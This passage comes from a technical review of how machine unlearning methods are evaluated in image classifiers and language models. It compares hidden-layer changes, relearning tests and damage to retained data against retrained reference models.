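Much of the variation for fine-tuning may come from its learning rate. Jeon and colleagues used 0.00001 for the single CIFAR-10 class and 0.0001 for the scattered images. They also fine-tuned a second model on the single-class task at 0.00005, to show that the index can use a reference other than the retrained model. They don't report this second model's own index, but it can be calculated, because using a reference with index x changes a method's index from v to (v − x)/(1 − x). Ordinary fine-tuning's index changed from 0.671 to 0.662, so x is about 0.03. Raising the learning rate fivefold, with the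 same loss and data, therefore removed nearly all the excess information. On CIFAR-100 the same calculation gives 0.25, down from 0.61. Jeon and colleagues imply that the higher rate lowers test accuracy somewhat.

### What an index above 1 means for Bad Teacher

Bad Teacher's index of slightly more than 1 could equally come from a network that hasn't changed or one that has changed a lot. The head can only produce near-uniform predictions on forgotten images and confident ones on retained images if the two groups have different features, so Bad Teacher's training, unlike retraining, encourages the network to keep the forgotten class recognisable. The RULER experiment, in which a simplified Bad Teacher moved forgotten records away from retained ones, is consistent with this.

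The index can also be low when a network performs poorly. A ResNet-18 with random weights scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a method that resets and retrains the last layers scored −0.05, close to the ideal, but its accuracy on retained images was 72%, compared with the retrained model's 89%. Jeon and colleagues therefore warn against using the index alone.

They also built a deliberately superficial method to show how little the usual tests detect. It freezes everything except the head, which it trains to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class blocked out. This took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10. In a membership inference attack, the resulting model matched the retrained model more closely than five established methods did, although none of its hidden features had changed.

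### Bringing the class back

If a network still separates the forgotten class from the others, it should be easy to teach it that class again. Jeon and colleagues gave each network a new, randomly initialised head and trained only that head on 2% of the data. The new head recognised more than 82% of test images of the forgotten class when it used Bad Teacher's features, but no more than 41% when it used a retrained model's. This is good evidence that Bad Teacher leaves information about the forgotten class that retraining would not.

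Yong and colleagues let the whole network learn and gave it only five images of the forgotten class. They counted the epochs until it recognised 90% of that class's test images:

| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on retained test images afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
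| Amnesiac unlearning | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) shrinks the weights that matter mainly to the forget set. It recovered sooner than the retrained models and did less harm to the other classes, so its features probably kept some information about the forgotten class. SCRUB recovered fastest, but a network that gives the same answer to every photograph would get the same result, with a perfect score on one class and zero on the rest. SCRUB's recovery in five epochs is therefore not evidence that it retained information about the forgotten class.

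Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts or overwrites what the network learned from the forget set rather than forgetting it gradually, never recovered. Its CKA to the retrained models on forgotten images was 0.087, compared with 0.580 for the original model. Yong and colleagues list it among the methods that forget at the output but not in the representation, but a score that low suggests the representation was heavily altered.

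Their statistical test is also two-sided. They resampled their ten retrained models 10,000 times and counted how often each method's scores fell outside the range of those models' scores. Nearly every method fell outside on every measure, while a held-out retrained model mostly stayed inside. The test shows that the features are wrong, but not whether the method changed them too little or too much.

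Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, try to restore a forgotten class without using any real images. They draw random points in the space of the last hidden layer and classify them with the unlearned network's own head. For each retained class, they keep the labels of the most confidently classified points and relabel the least confident ones, which should lie near a boundary between classes, as the forgotten class. Then they train only the head on both groups and test the network on real photographs.

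It may seem odd that random points can teach a network to recognise cats. In one training step, the relabelled points push the head's weights for "cat" towards their own average. Ignoring a correction term, the scores of real cats then improve relative to another class if

μ_S · μ_E > 0

where μ_S is the average of the relabelled points and μ_E is the average feature vector of real cat photographs. If μ_S is (1, 0.5) and μ_E is (2, 1), the product is 2.5 and the cat scores rise. The relabelled points need not look like cats in any other respect.

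A model retrained without cats can also meet this condition. Dehghani and colleagues therefore compute a relearning score that combines the recovery of the forgotten class with the accuracy kept on the others, then subtract the score of a model retrained without that class. They tested ResNet-18 and two vision transformers on three datasets. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some of these scored higher than the retrained model.

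### A network can recognise what it never saw

Most of the evidence for leftover memory depends on this subtraction. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that weakens the late units most active on the forgotten images, and compares it with SSD and a variant of SSD. It reports that none of the methods removes the class from the last hidden layer. It also reports that simply blocking the class's score at the output came as close to retraining as any method, which fits the experiments with superficial methods above.

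If a class can still be distinguished using a network's features after unlearning, this is leftover memory only if retraining without that class would have removed the distinction, and often it wouldn't. For example, a fur feature that a network needs to recognise dogs also separates cats from trucks, so a new classifier trained on labelled cat images can use it even if the network never saw a cat.

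Jeon and colleagues trained an attack on the activations of a ResNet-18 to pick out images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class. It succeeded 99.98% of the time on the original model and 94.89% on a model retrained without that class. A 95% success rate on an unlearned model would therefore probably look like failed unlearning to anyone who had not also tested a retrained model.

The same holds on a larger scale. When Kim and colleagues plotted the features of their ImageNet networks in two dimensions, the forgotten classes formed distinct clusters in the retrained model as well as in the original. The features that the retrained model learned from the other 900 classes were rich enough to group photographs from classes it hadn't trained on. In the harder test with birds, the retrained model had trained without the 100 most bird-like classes, but its accuracy was still 23.9%, far above the 0.5%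 expected from guessing among 200 species.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the test. With a new head and little data, the retrained model reached 41% and the original did far better. With the attack on activations, the two were five percentage points apart. No fixed level of recoverability proves that a network has retained what it was meant to forget, so each test needs its own retrained model as a control. Bad Teacher's 82% and SSD's quick recovery pass this check, but the presence of a class in the last layer is not enough on its own.

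### When the forget set is a few photographs

CKA is nearly useless for evaluating sample unlearning. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single photograph is unlikely to shift the overall arrangement of the features enough for CKA to detect, so a high score after sample unlearning can't show that a method changed the network too little.

Probes work better when the forget set is a random sample of the training data than when it is a whole class. In *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) train a nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish the forget set from test images by their features. A retrained model has seen neither group, so their features should be similar and the classifier should do no better than chance. Accuracy above chance on an unlearned model is therefore a trace of training,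 and the objection about cats and trucks doesn't apply. Sepahvand and colleagues report that some existing methods are vulnerable to this kind of attack, and they propose a method that trains the features to defeat it.

A small change is often the correct one. Jeon and colleagues removed 500 images from each CIFAR-10 class, and the model retrained without them still classified 96% of them correctly. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, found that vision transformers memorise much as convolutional networks do. They memorise a small number of examples strongly, while many others have little effect.

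Zhao and colleagues start the original and the retrained transformer from the same initial weights, which removes one accidental source of difference between them. They run fine-tuning and NegGrad+ mostly inside a framework that sorts the forget set by memorisation and unlearns it in three stages. The resulting networks depend on this schedule as well as on the loss, so NegGrad+ results from this framework may not hold when the method is run in a single pass.

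### How one network can show both errors

Two teams tested SCRUB on the same task, forgetting one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-18, and reached opposite conclusions about whether it worked. SCRUB scored −0.06, almost perfect, on the index of Jeon and colleagues, but the CKA scores of Yong and colleagues showed that it left the network less like a retrained model than the original was. Different settings may explain part of this, but the results are compatible because the index depends on how easily a classifier can pick out the forgotten images, while CKA depends on how all the images are arranged. If a retrained network mixes cats in with dogs and SCRUB mixes them in with trucks, cats may be equally hard to find in both networks even though the arrangements differ a great deal.

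An unlearning method can also change the target feature too little while moving the features as a whole further than retraining does. Suppose retraining lowers a cat feature from 10 to 2 and changes nothing else, so the features move a distance of 8. An unlearning method lowers the cat feature only to 8 but also shifts a hundred unrelated features by 1 each, so the features move a distance of √(2² + 100), or about 10.2. A probe finds the cat feature nearly intact, so the method seems to have done too little, yet the features moved further than they did in retraining. Both results are correct, because most of the distance comes from unrelated features that didn't need to change.

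These studies can also miss changes in the early layers. Kim and colleagues measured CKA where the features enter the classifier, Yong and colleagues analysed the last hidden layer, and the index for ResNet-18 covers only the last two blocks. Jeon and colleagues did measure the information in the early layers, but their estimate involves retraining the rest of the network from scratch. If an unlearning method replaced every edge filter in the first layer with a different one that worked equally well, the retrained layers would adapt to the new filters and the estimate would hardly change.

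## Language and multimodal models

The classifier experiments compare each unlearned network with one retrained from scratch. Large language models cost too much to retrain for this purpose, so researchers use other comparisons. Some compare the unlearned model only with the original, which shows how much unlearning changed it but not how much it should have. Others fine-tune an existing model on new data, unlearn part of that data, and compare the result with a reference model fine-tuned on the rest. The reference starts from the same pre-trained weights as the original, so it can stand in for a retrained model only if the forget set comes from the fine-tuning data.

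A language model is also a classifier, but at every position in a text it chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) from tens of thousands. Unlearning a sentence therefore lowers the scores of ordinary words as well as private ones. TOFU, a standard test, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the adjacent word pairs in its forget set also occur in its retain set.

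### Collapse within tens of steps

When Yin and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, the model's general performance collapsed within tens of steps. One might expect this, because the loss diverges steadily even in logistic regression.

Adding ordinary training on the retain set, as NegGrad+ does, only sometimes prevents this. Language-model researchers usually call the combination GradDiff. Yin and colleagues scored how useful each model remained by combining nine measurements on retained material. GradDiff scored 0.47 on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with about 0.6 for the least damaging methods, and it collapsed on an eight-billion-parameter model.

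Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied the strength of unlearning. They removed abstracts of scientific papers and computer code from Yi-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters. The deletion requests came in a series, and each one changed the model left by the request before it. The table gives the model's accuracy on the forget set, followed by its accuracy on the retain set:

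| Learning rate | Requests | Gradient ascent alone | With a retain term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0 | 78.9% / 65.5% | 78.9% / 65.5% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% / 14.4% | 78.8% / 65.5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% / 6.2% | 3.6% / 3.1% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% / 36.1% | 77.0% / 64.0% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 2.3% |

In these runs, the retain term prevented the collapse only when it also prevented nearly all the forgetting. With 100 requests, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ left the model almost unchanged, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ made it collapse. A different retain-term weight, or a learning rate between these two, might have worked better.

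Methods that don't make the model collapse tend to change its outputs too little. Yin and colleagues measured the margin between the log-probability of the correct token and that of its strongest competitor, at the point in each answer where the model was least certain. They tested 14 methods on three sizes of Llama model. In 41 of the 42 combinations, the margin on forgotten answers stayed above that of a reference model trained only on the retain set. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, where the margin fell below the reference's only because the whole model had broken down. The margin depends only on output probabilities, so these results don't show how much the hidden layers changed.

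### Collapse that relearning can reverse

Xu and colleagues looked inside the models. For each layer, they ran the same texts through the original and the unlearned model and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of features varies most. Their PCA similarity is the cosine between the two models' leading directions. They also measured how far the average feature vector moved along the original model's two leading directions, and combined the layers into a mean PCA distance:

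(1/L) Σ_l √(a_l² + b_l²)

Here L is the number of layers, and a_l and b_l are the movements along the two directions in layer l. CKA and the Fisher information were also calculated layer by layer.

They then fine-tuned each unlearned model briefly on no more text than the forget set contained. They call forgetting "reversible" if this relearning restores accuracy on the forget set, and "catastrophic" if unlearning also destroyed accuracy on the retain set. Gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with 100 requests and relearning on the forget set itself, produced both reversible and irreversible collapse:

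| Learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | PCA distance, unlearned | PCA distance, relearned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

At the highest learning rate, the features moved more than ten times as far as at the other two, although the accuracies after unlearning look like varying degrees of the same failure. CKA with the original model also fell close to zero in most layers at that rate and did not recover. The features of retained text moved by 121.5, almost as far as those of forgotten text, and accuracy on retained text fell to zero. This is clear evidence of excessive change in the hidden layers, even without a retrained model for comparison, because retraining on the retained text could not have produced such a model.

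At the two lower rates, unlearning also went too far at the output, since the model could no longer predict text it was supposed to keep. But brief fine-tuning almost restored its original features, so most of what the hidden layers had learned was still usable. Accuracy did not recover when the model was given examples in the prompt, asked reworded questions, jailbroken or stored at lower precision. In a run at 6 × 10⁻⁶, it stayed at about zero after each of these and rose to 78% after relearning.

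Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how changes in successive layers combine. For example, in a chain of 32 layers that each multiply their input by one weight, raising every weight by 1% raises the output by 37%, slightly more than the 32% from adding up the layers' separate effects. Raising every weight by 10% makes the output 21 times as large, while adding up the separate effects would make it only 4.2 times as large. This is an intuition rather than a proof, because real language models have shortcut connections and rescale their features, which limits such growth.

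The outcome also depended on the method. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, gradient ascent caused irreversible collapse with or without a retain term, as did training on random labels. NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the model forgets, lowered forget accuracy to 37.8%, and relearning brought it back to 57.0%. For a single request at learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, Xu and colleagues class all six of their main methods as reversible and non-catastrophic. After one request with gradient ascent, accuracy on the retain set fell by at least 11.5 percentage points while CKA stayed near 1 in every layer, so the outputs had changed far more than the hidden features.

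No single learning rate is safe for all models and data. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, 100 requests to unlearn mathematical problems permanently reduced Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score from 80.1% to zero, while Yi-6B, which was unlearning easier texts, recovered from the same number of requests at the same rate. PCA distances are also hard to compare between models because they aren't adjusted for the size of the features. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent reduced forget accuracy to 0.1% at a distance of 1.8, while Qwen3-14B still had a forget accuracy of 75.2% at a distance of 25.9.

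### What recovery does and doesn't prove

Relearning is an imperfect test of what a model has lost, because it can itself damage the model. After six unlearning requests at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ with a retain term, Yi-6B still scored 37.8% on GSM8K, close to its original 39.6%. After relearning, it scored 7.3%, and its accuracy on the forget set had dropped from 77.0% to 61.6%. Relearning, rather than unlearning, may therefore have caused some of the failures to recover at this learning rate.

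A successful recovery doesn't show that the model kept its memory of the forgotten texts, either. Xu and colleagues took a model with zero accuracy on the forget set and relearned it on three kinds of data:

| Amount of relearning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the forget set's size | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
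| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text restored most of the accuracy, though it can't teach the model what a particular abstract said. Much of that accuracy probably reflects a general ability to predict English and code, which a model retrained without the forget set would also have. The rest might come from memory of the specific texts, but measuring it would require a model that had never seen them.

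In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues never found forgetting that was both permanent and confined to the forget set. They came closest by combining gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, which restricts updates to influential weights. After 50 requests, forget accuracy was 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. The change was fairly selective, since the features of forgotten text had moved by 26.0 and those of retained text by 8.4. But accuracy on the retain set had fallen by 14 points, and these tests never used the forget set for relearning, although it had been by far the most effective relearning data in the earlier comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore call the result only "seemingly irreversible".

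### Change that gathers near the output

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, made much smaller deletions. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on its invented authors and then unlearned two of them (1%). Their main method trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the correct answer, and includes a term to protect the retained answers. In English, the score for correct answers about the forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3.

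The model's features were compared before and after unlearning on the same questions, at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins. Their cosine similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and dropped sharply only near the output. The exception was Chinese, where similarity fell somewhat more in the earlier layers and the average of the features shifted markedly between about layers 8 and 18, before the usual change near the output. The reason for this difference is unclear.

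The early layers still changed slightly for the other languages. Xiang and colleagues split the change for each question into a part common to all questions and a part specific to that question. The common part was roughly the same size at every depth, while the specific part grew towards the output. CKA computed on the forgotten questions alone would not detect the common part.

To remove that common part, Xiang and colleagues unlearned a different set of authors, averaged the resulting change in each layer and subtracted this average from the first unlearned model's features as it answered. This restored more than half of the lost score in English on Qwen2.5-7B and about 90% on Gemma2-9B. They chose the strength of the subtraction using the forgotten questions themselves, so these figures are upper limits. On Gemma2-9B, the best recovery scores after gradient ascent ranged from 42% to 81%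 across the five languages.

The recovery is better evidence of leftover memory than a classifier's ability to separate cats from trucks, because a model can't infer the details of an invented author's life from facts about other invented authors. Random changes of the same size restored much less. So unlearning had left much of the targeted information in the model and had mostly changed how the model used it.

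Xiang and colleagues also expected a properly unlearned model to resemble the base model, before any fine-tuning on TOFU, but found no such resemblance. This is weaker evidence of failure, because the base model had never seen the 198 retained authors either. A model fine-tuned on only those 198 would also differ from the base model, and would probably be closer to the original model. Their comparison of the layers doesn't include such a model, so we can't tell whether the late layers changed too much. A correct deletion should change them somewhat, because the answers change, but it would probably not teach the model to refuse.

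### The right accuracies with the wrong activations

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, did use reference models. They fine-tuned three vision-language models from the LLaVA family, which answer questions about images, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The forget set was 100 of these questions, and they trained the reference models on the other 900. All the training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen.

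Khan and colleagues first checked that there was something to forget. The original model had to beat the reference by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set, with nearly equal accuracy on the retain set. The MLLMU-Bench benchmark failed this test with a gap of 12.7 points. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, so a random split would put copies of about half the forget set into the retain set. They removed the duplicates. They also showed two errors that can easily go unnoticed. When they calculated the loss over the whole prompt instead of just the answer, training finished normally but the model memorised nothing specific to the forget set. A lenient scoring rule gave wrong answers nearly the same marks as right ones.

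They then made 234 unlearned models with six methods and three learning rates. The methods included gradient ascent, GradDiff, fine-tuning on the retain set, random labels and NPO. In 64 of the models, accuracy on the retain set fell below 70%, and Khan and colleagues classed these as collapsed. They compared the remaining 170 with the reference, and asked whether each was closer to it than the original model had been:

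| Measure | Closer than the original | Not closer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on the forget and retain sets | 132 | 38 |
| Output probabilities on the forget set | 65 | 105 |
| Activation distance on the forget set | 11 | 159 |

The 11 models with a smaller activation distance than the original improved on it by at most 2.2%. The median model ended 13% to 31% further from the reference than the original was, depending on the model family and benchmark. The result hardly changed when Khan and colleagues set the threshold for collapse at 60% or 80% instead.

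Activation distance here compares hidden features, not output probabilities. It is the Euclidean distance between the two models' features in the language model's second-to-last layer, averaged over all the image and question tokens in the prompt. The experiment therefore shows a mismatch late in the network, but not whether the early layers or the image encoder changed. Averaging over so many tokens could also hide a change concentrated at the last token, where Xiang and colleagues looked.

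An increase of 13% to 31% in distance from the reference could come from a moderate movement in the wrong direction or a very large one in the right direction. If the original is at a distance r from the reference, a movement at right angles to the line between them need only be about 0.5r to 0.85r long. A movement straight towards the reference would have to overshoot it and reach a length of 2.13r to 2.31r. Off-target change seems the more likely explanation for models that still work well, but Khan and colleagues do not report how far the unlearned models moved from the original, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

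They conclude that gradient-based unlearning doesn't find the direction from the original model to the reference. Another possible reason is that they trained only one reference for each setting. Two references with different seeds might be as far apart as the original and the reference, and then no method could be expected to close the distance. Even then, the unlearned models moved the features further away unnecessarily, but these models might still lie within the normal range for reference models.

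### The same methods at three strengths

The reference models answered 77% to 85% of the questions in the forget set correctly, because they could infer some answers from what they had learned elsewhere. Forget accuracy below that range therefore suggests over-unlearning. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, most methods barely changed the model. At 10⁻⁴, gradient ascent, GradDiff, random labels and NPO all pushed forget accuracy far below the reference models' range and also reduced retain accuracy.

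Changing the learning rate can reverse a ranking of the methods. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMBench at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, methods with lower forget accuracy generally came closer to the reference's accuracies. At 10⁻⁴, the order was exactly reversed. Fine-tuning on the retain set came closest at 10⁻⁴, and GradDiff came closest at 3 × 10⁻⁵. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore make almost any of these methods look best.

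Khan and colleagues also found signs that the models had forgotten too little, but only after changing how they trained the original model. With ordinary fine-tuning, the LLaVA and BakLLaVA models had mostly memorised each question in its exact form, and much of their advantage over the reference disappeared when the answer options were reordered. Khan and colleagues then trained LLaVA with the options in several orders, so that it learned the content of the answers. On the ScienceQA benchmark, the unlearned models got some questions wrong in the original order but answered 25% of these correctly in every new order. The reference did so for 6%. On MMBench the figures were close, at 9% and 7%.

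Only one of the 26 usable models from this second experiment was closer to the reference in activation distance than the original was. So on ScienceQA, unlearning left some of the answers recoverable and moved the late features further from the reference's.

### What remains unknown without a retrained model

Distance from the original model can't show whether unlearning went too far unless the model is unchanged or has collapsed completely. A PCA distance of 10 in Yi-6B, for example, might be more or less than retraining would have caused. Even a retrained Yi-6B could help only if it shared a starting point with the original, because PCA distance, like feature distance, means little between models with different starting points.

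The fine-tuned references avoid this problem but cover only facts that a model learned recently from a small dataset. Khan and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both warn that knowledge from pre-training may respond differently. A fact that appears in thousands of web pages is also harder to assign to a forget set, and a model retrained without the pages in that set might still infer the fact from others.

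The largest gap in the evidence is that no experiment here tests whether unlearning changes a language model's early layers more than retraining would. Xu and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues examined every layer but had no reference to compare them with. Khan and colleagues had a reference but measured only one late layer.

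## Damage to retained data and signs that give the deletion away

Excess change inside a network matters most if it affects the network's answers. The network might get worse at retained images that resemble the forgotten ones. Its answers on the forgotten images might also become so unusual that an outsider can tell which images were deleted. Researchers have found both problems, but they detected them in the outputs, which doesn't establish whether changes in the hidden layers cause them.

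### How ascent on one example spreads to its neighbours

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, work out the damage for linear regression. The original model is the least-squares fit to all the data, and gradient ascent raises the squared error on one forgotten example, x_f. Let e be the original model's error on that example and η the learning rate. Each step multiplies the error on x_f by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖². It also shifts the prediction for any other example x_q by 2η(x_q · x_f) times the current error on x_f. Over T steps, the shifts add up to

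(x_q · x_f) · g · e, where g = [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1] / ‖x_f‖²

If the labels contain random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by about

(x_q · x_f)² · g² · σ²

plus a remainder that shrinks as the training set grows.

For example, suppose x_f has length 1, η is 0.05 and σ² is 1. The error on x_f then grows by 10% per step. After 10 steps it is 2.59 times its original size, so g is 1.59.

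| Overlap x_q · x_f | Excess squared error after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.06 | 26.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 8.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The damage grows with the square of the overlap, so it is 81 times as large for the closest example in the table as for the one with an overlap of 0.1.

Retraining also shifts the predictions for neighbours, but by much less. With 1,000 training examples and two uncorrelated features of variance 1, it shifts them by about (x_q · x_f)e/1000. The first ascent step alone shifts them a hundred times as far in the same direction, so the damage in this example comes from overshooting. The result requires more training examples than features, because otherwise the model could fit x_f perfectly, in which case e would be zero and ascent would change nothing.

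Adding training on the retain set doesn't fully solve the problem. Dolgova and Stich prove this for random labels in a logistic regression with enough weights to fit all its data. Suppose the retained example (1, 0) has a score of 2 and the forgotten example is (0.6, 0.8). Retraining gives the weights (2, 0). Random labels push the forgotten example's score to 0 while the retained one stays at 2, so the weights become (2, −1.5). A new example at (0.8, 0.6) then scores 0.7 instead of the retrained model's 1.6, and its probability drops from 83% to 67%. The same calculation should hold for Bad Teacher with a perfectly uniform teacher, which has the same target on the forget set. Accuracy on the retain set can therefore be perfect even when predictions on new images near the forget set get worse.

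### Deleting half the couches

To test this in real networks, Dolgova and Stich deleted half of the couch photographs in CIFAR-100 from a ResNet-56 and kept the other 250 in the retain set. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs. Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set and changes them accordingly.

| Model | All retained images | Retained couches | Deleted couches | Test couches |
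| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained | 99.9% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6% | 66.6% | 68.6% | 31.0% |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6% | 74.6% | 70.6% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 94.6% | 88.2% | 73.2% | 50.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 94.1% | 95.2% | 79.0% | 58.6% |

Compared with retraining, gradient ascent lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on the whole retain set but 33.1 points on the retained couches. Those couches make up about 0.5% of the retain set, so misclassifying all of them would lower the average by only about half a point. Influence unlearning lost almost nothing on average but 25 points on the couches.

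Gradient ascent also forgot too little. The network still recognised 68.6% of the deleted couches, well above the retrained model's 47.4%, and it did slightly worse on the couches it was supposed to keep. A loss computed only on the deleted couches does little to make the network treat the others differently.

Fine-tuning lost 5.8 points overall and 4.5 on the retained couches, so its damage was not concentrated near the forget set. This makes sense, because its loss has no term that pushes couches away from their label.

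Dolgova and Stich also sorted the retained and test images by their similarity to the deleted couch images, measured as the cosine between each image's features in the original model's last hidden layer and the average features of the couch images. The gap to the retrained model was largest for the most similar images. The pattern held when they deleted 90% of the class, tried five other classes, or used a vision transformer on photographs of house numbers.

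The damage depends on the settings. For each method, Dolgova and Stich looked for the settings that gave the lowest accuracy on the deleted images while keeping at least 70% accuracy on retained couches and 90% overall. Gradient ascent, at 66.6%, missed the 70% minimum. With a smaller learning rate, the network would probably have recognised more of the retained couches, but also more of the deleted ones.

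They blame the damage on training the network towards wrong answers. A retrained network would still recognise about half of the deleted couches, whereas random labels train the network to get them wrong. When they replaced the random labels with the predictions of a small network trained on the 1,000 most similar retained images, accuracy was 97.4% on the retained couches and 53.4% on the deleted ones. When the small network was trained on randomly chosen retained images instead, accuracy on the deleted couches dropped to 20.0%, far below the retrained network's.

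### A score that needs no retained data

A developer who no longer has the retained data can't run this kind of check. Ha and colleagues designed their over-unlearning score, OU@ε, for that situation. As described earlier, it compares the original and unlearned models' probabilities on slightly altered forget-set images. They alter each image in three small steps that raise the original model's loss, without changing any input value by more than ε = 0.03. The score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the unlearned model's probabilities and the original's, rescaled without the forgotten class. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical and at most 0.69 with natural logarithms.

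Suppose the original model gives an altered cat photograph the probabilities 0.5 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Removing the cat class and rescaling the rest gives 0.8 for dog and 0.2 for truck. An unlearned model with these same two probabilities scores 0, and one that swaps them scores 0.19. A model that gives all three classes one third each, as Bad Teacher's training encourages, scores 0.17. This is only an illustration, because Ha and colleagues didn't test Bad Teacher, SCRUB or fine-tuning.

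They tested nine other methods by removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. They also measured accuracy on the 2% of retained test images (about 180) whose features were closest to the forgotten class's average. The table includes Boundary Shrink, which relabels each forgotten image as the nearest other class, and UNSC, which restricts the directions in which the weights can change.

| Model | OU@ε | All retained test images | Nearest 2% |
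| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | – | 94.0% | 57.8% |
| Retrained | 0.238 | 94.7% | 81.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.327 | 81.4% | 37.8% |
| Random labels | 0.156 | 91.4% | 61.7% |
| Boundary Shrink | 0.144 | 87.2% | 54.4% |
| UNSC | 0.158 | 93.9% | 75.6% |

The retrained model scored worse than seven of the nine methods, so a high OU@ε alone doesn't show excess change. Ha and colleagues would not see this as a flaw, because they want to preserve the original model's knowledge and explicitly don't treat retraining as the standard. But the score is also only loosely related to accuracy on the nearest images. Boundary Shrink scored slightly better than UNSC but was 21 points less accurate on those images.

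Retraining raised accuracy on the retained test images nearest the forgotten class from 57.8% to 81.1%, probably because a network without that class can no longer mistake them for it. Random labels seem to have helped slightly on these images compared with the original model, but accuracy was still 19 points below the retrained network's. Over all retained test images, the gap was only 3 points. For gradient ascent, the gap was 43 points on the nearest images and 13 overall. The larger gap on the nearest images agrees with the couch experiment, although this experiment removed the whole class.

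### Protecting the neighbours

Some methods limit the damage by resetting only the weights that matter most to the forget set and then training those weights on the retain set. They usually measure a weight's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the loss. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) subtract each weight's importance to the retain set from its importance to the forget set. For example, a weight with an importance of 0.9 to the forget set and 0.8 to the retain set scores 0.1. A weight with importances of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 0.4, so their method resets it first.

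One experiment deleted 5,000 random images from a ResNet-18 trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and matched each to the most similar retained image of the same class, which gave 4,575 neighbours. The earlier method, which does not account for importance to the retain set, left accuracy on these neighbours 0.31 points below the retrained model's. The best version of the new method reduced this gap to 0.04 points and the gap on test images from 2.58 points to 0.64.

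The gain on the neighbours is about 12 images, so the improvement on test images is the more substantial result. Four of the ten versions did worse on the neighbours than the earlier method. Two others protected the neighbours almost completely but left accuracy on the forget set nearly 4 points above the retrained model's.

This experiment also provides some evidence that damage doesn't always concentrate near the forget set. Under the earlier method, the neighbours lost less accuracy than the retain set as a whole, where the gap was 0.49 points. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the neighbours are mostly typical images, which a network easily relearns from similar ones, while rare images are harder to recover. The experiment also differed from gradient ascent on the couches in that the deleted images were scattered over all ten classes and the method ends with training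 on the retain set.

### When forgotten examples stand out

A high loss on the forget set can expose the deletion. Suppose a network retrained without 100 cat photographs has an average loss of 0.8 on them, the same as on new cat photographs. If unlearning instead raises their average loss to 6, anyone who can compute the losses can identify the deleted photographs. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

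Many membership inference attacks can't detect this effect because they only test whether the network still remembers an example. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) measures the share of forgotten images that an attack classifies as never trained on, and treats a higher share as better. Its method reached 0.99 on a CIFAR-100 class. Such a high share may be right for a whole class, which a retrained model wouldn't recognise either, but it would be suspicious for a random sample of images. *UNO* (2025) reports little evidence that unlearning makes generative models leak more, but its attack assumes that a low loss indicates membership.

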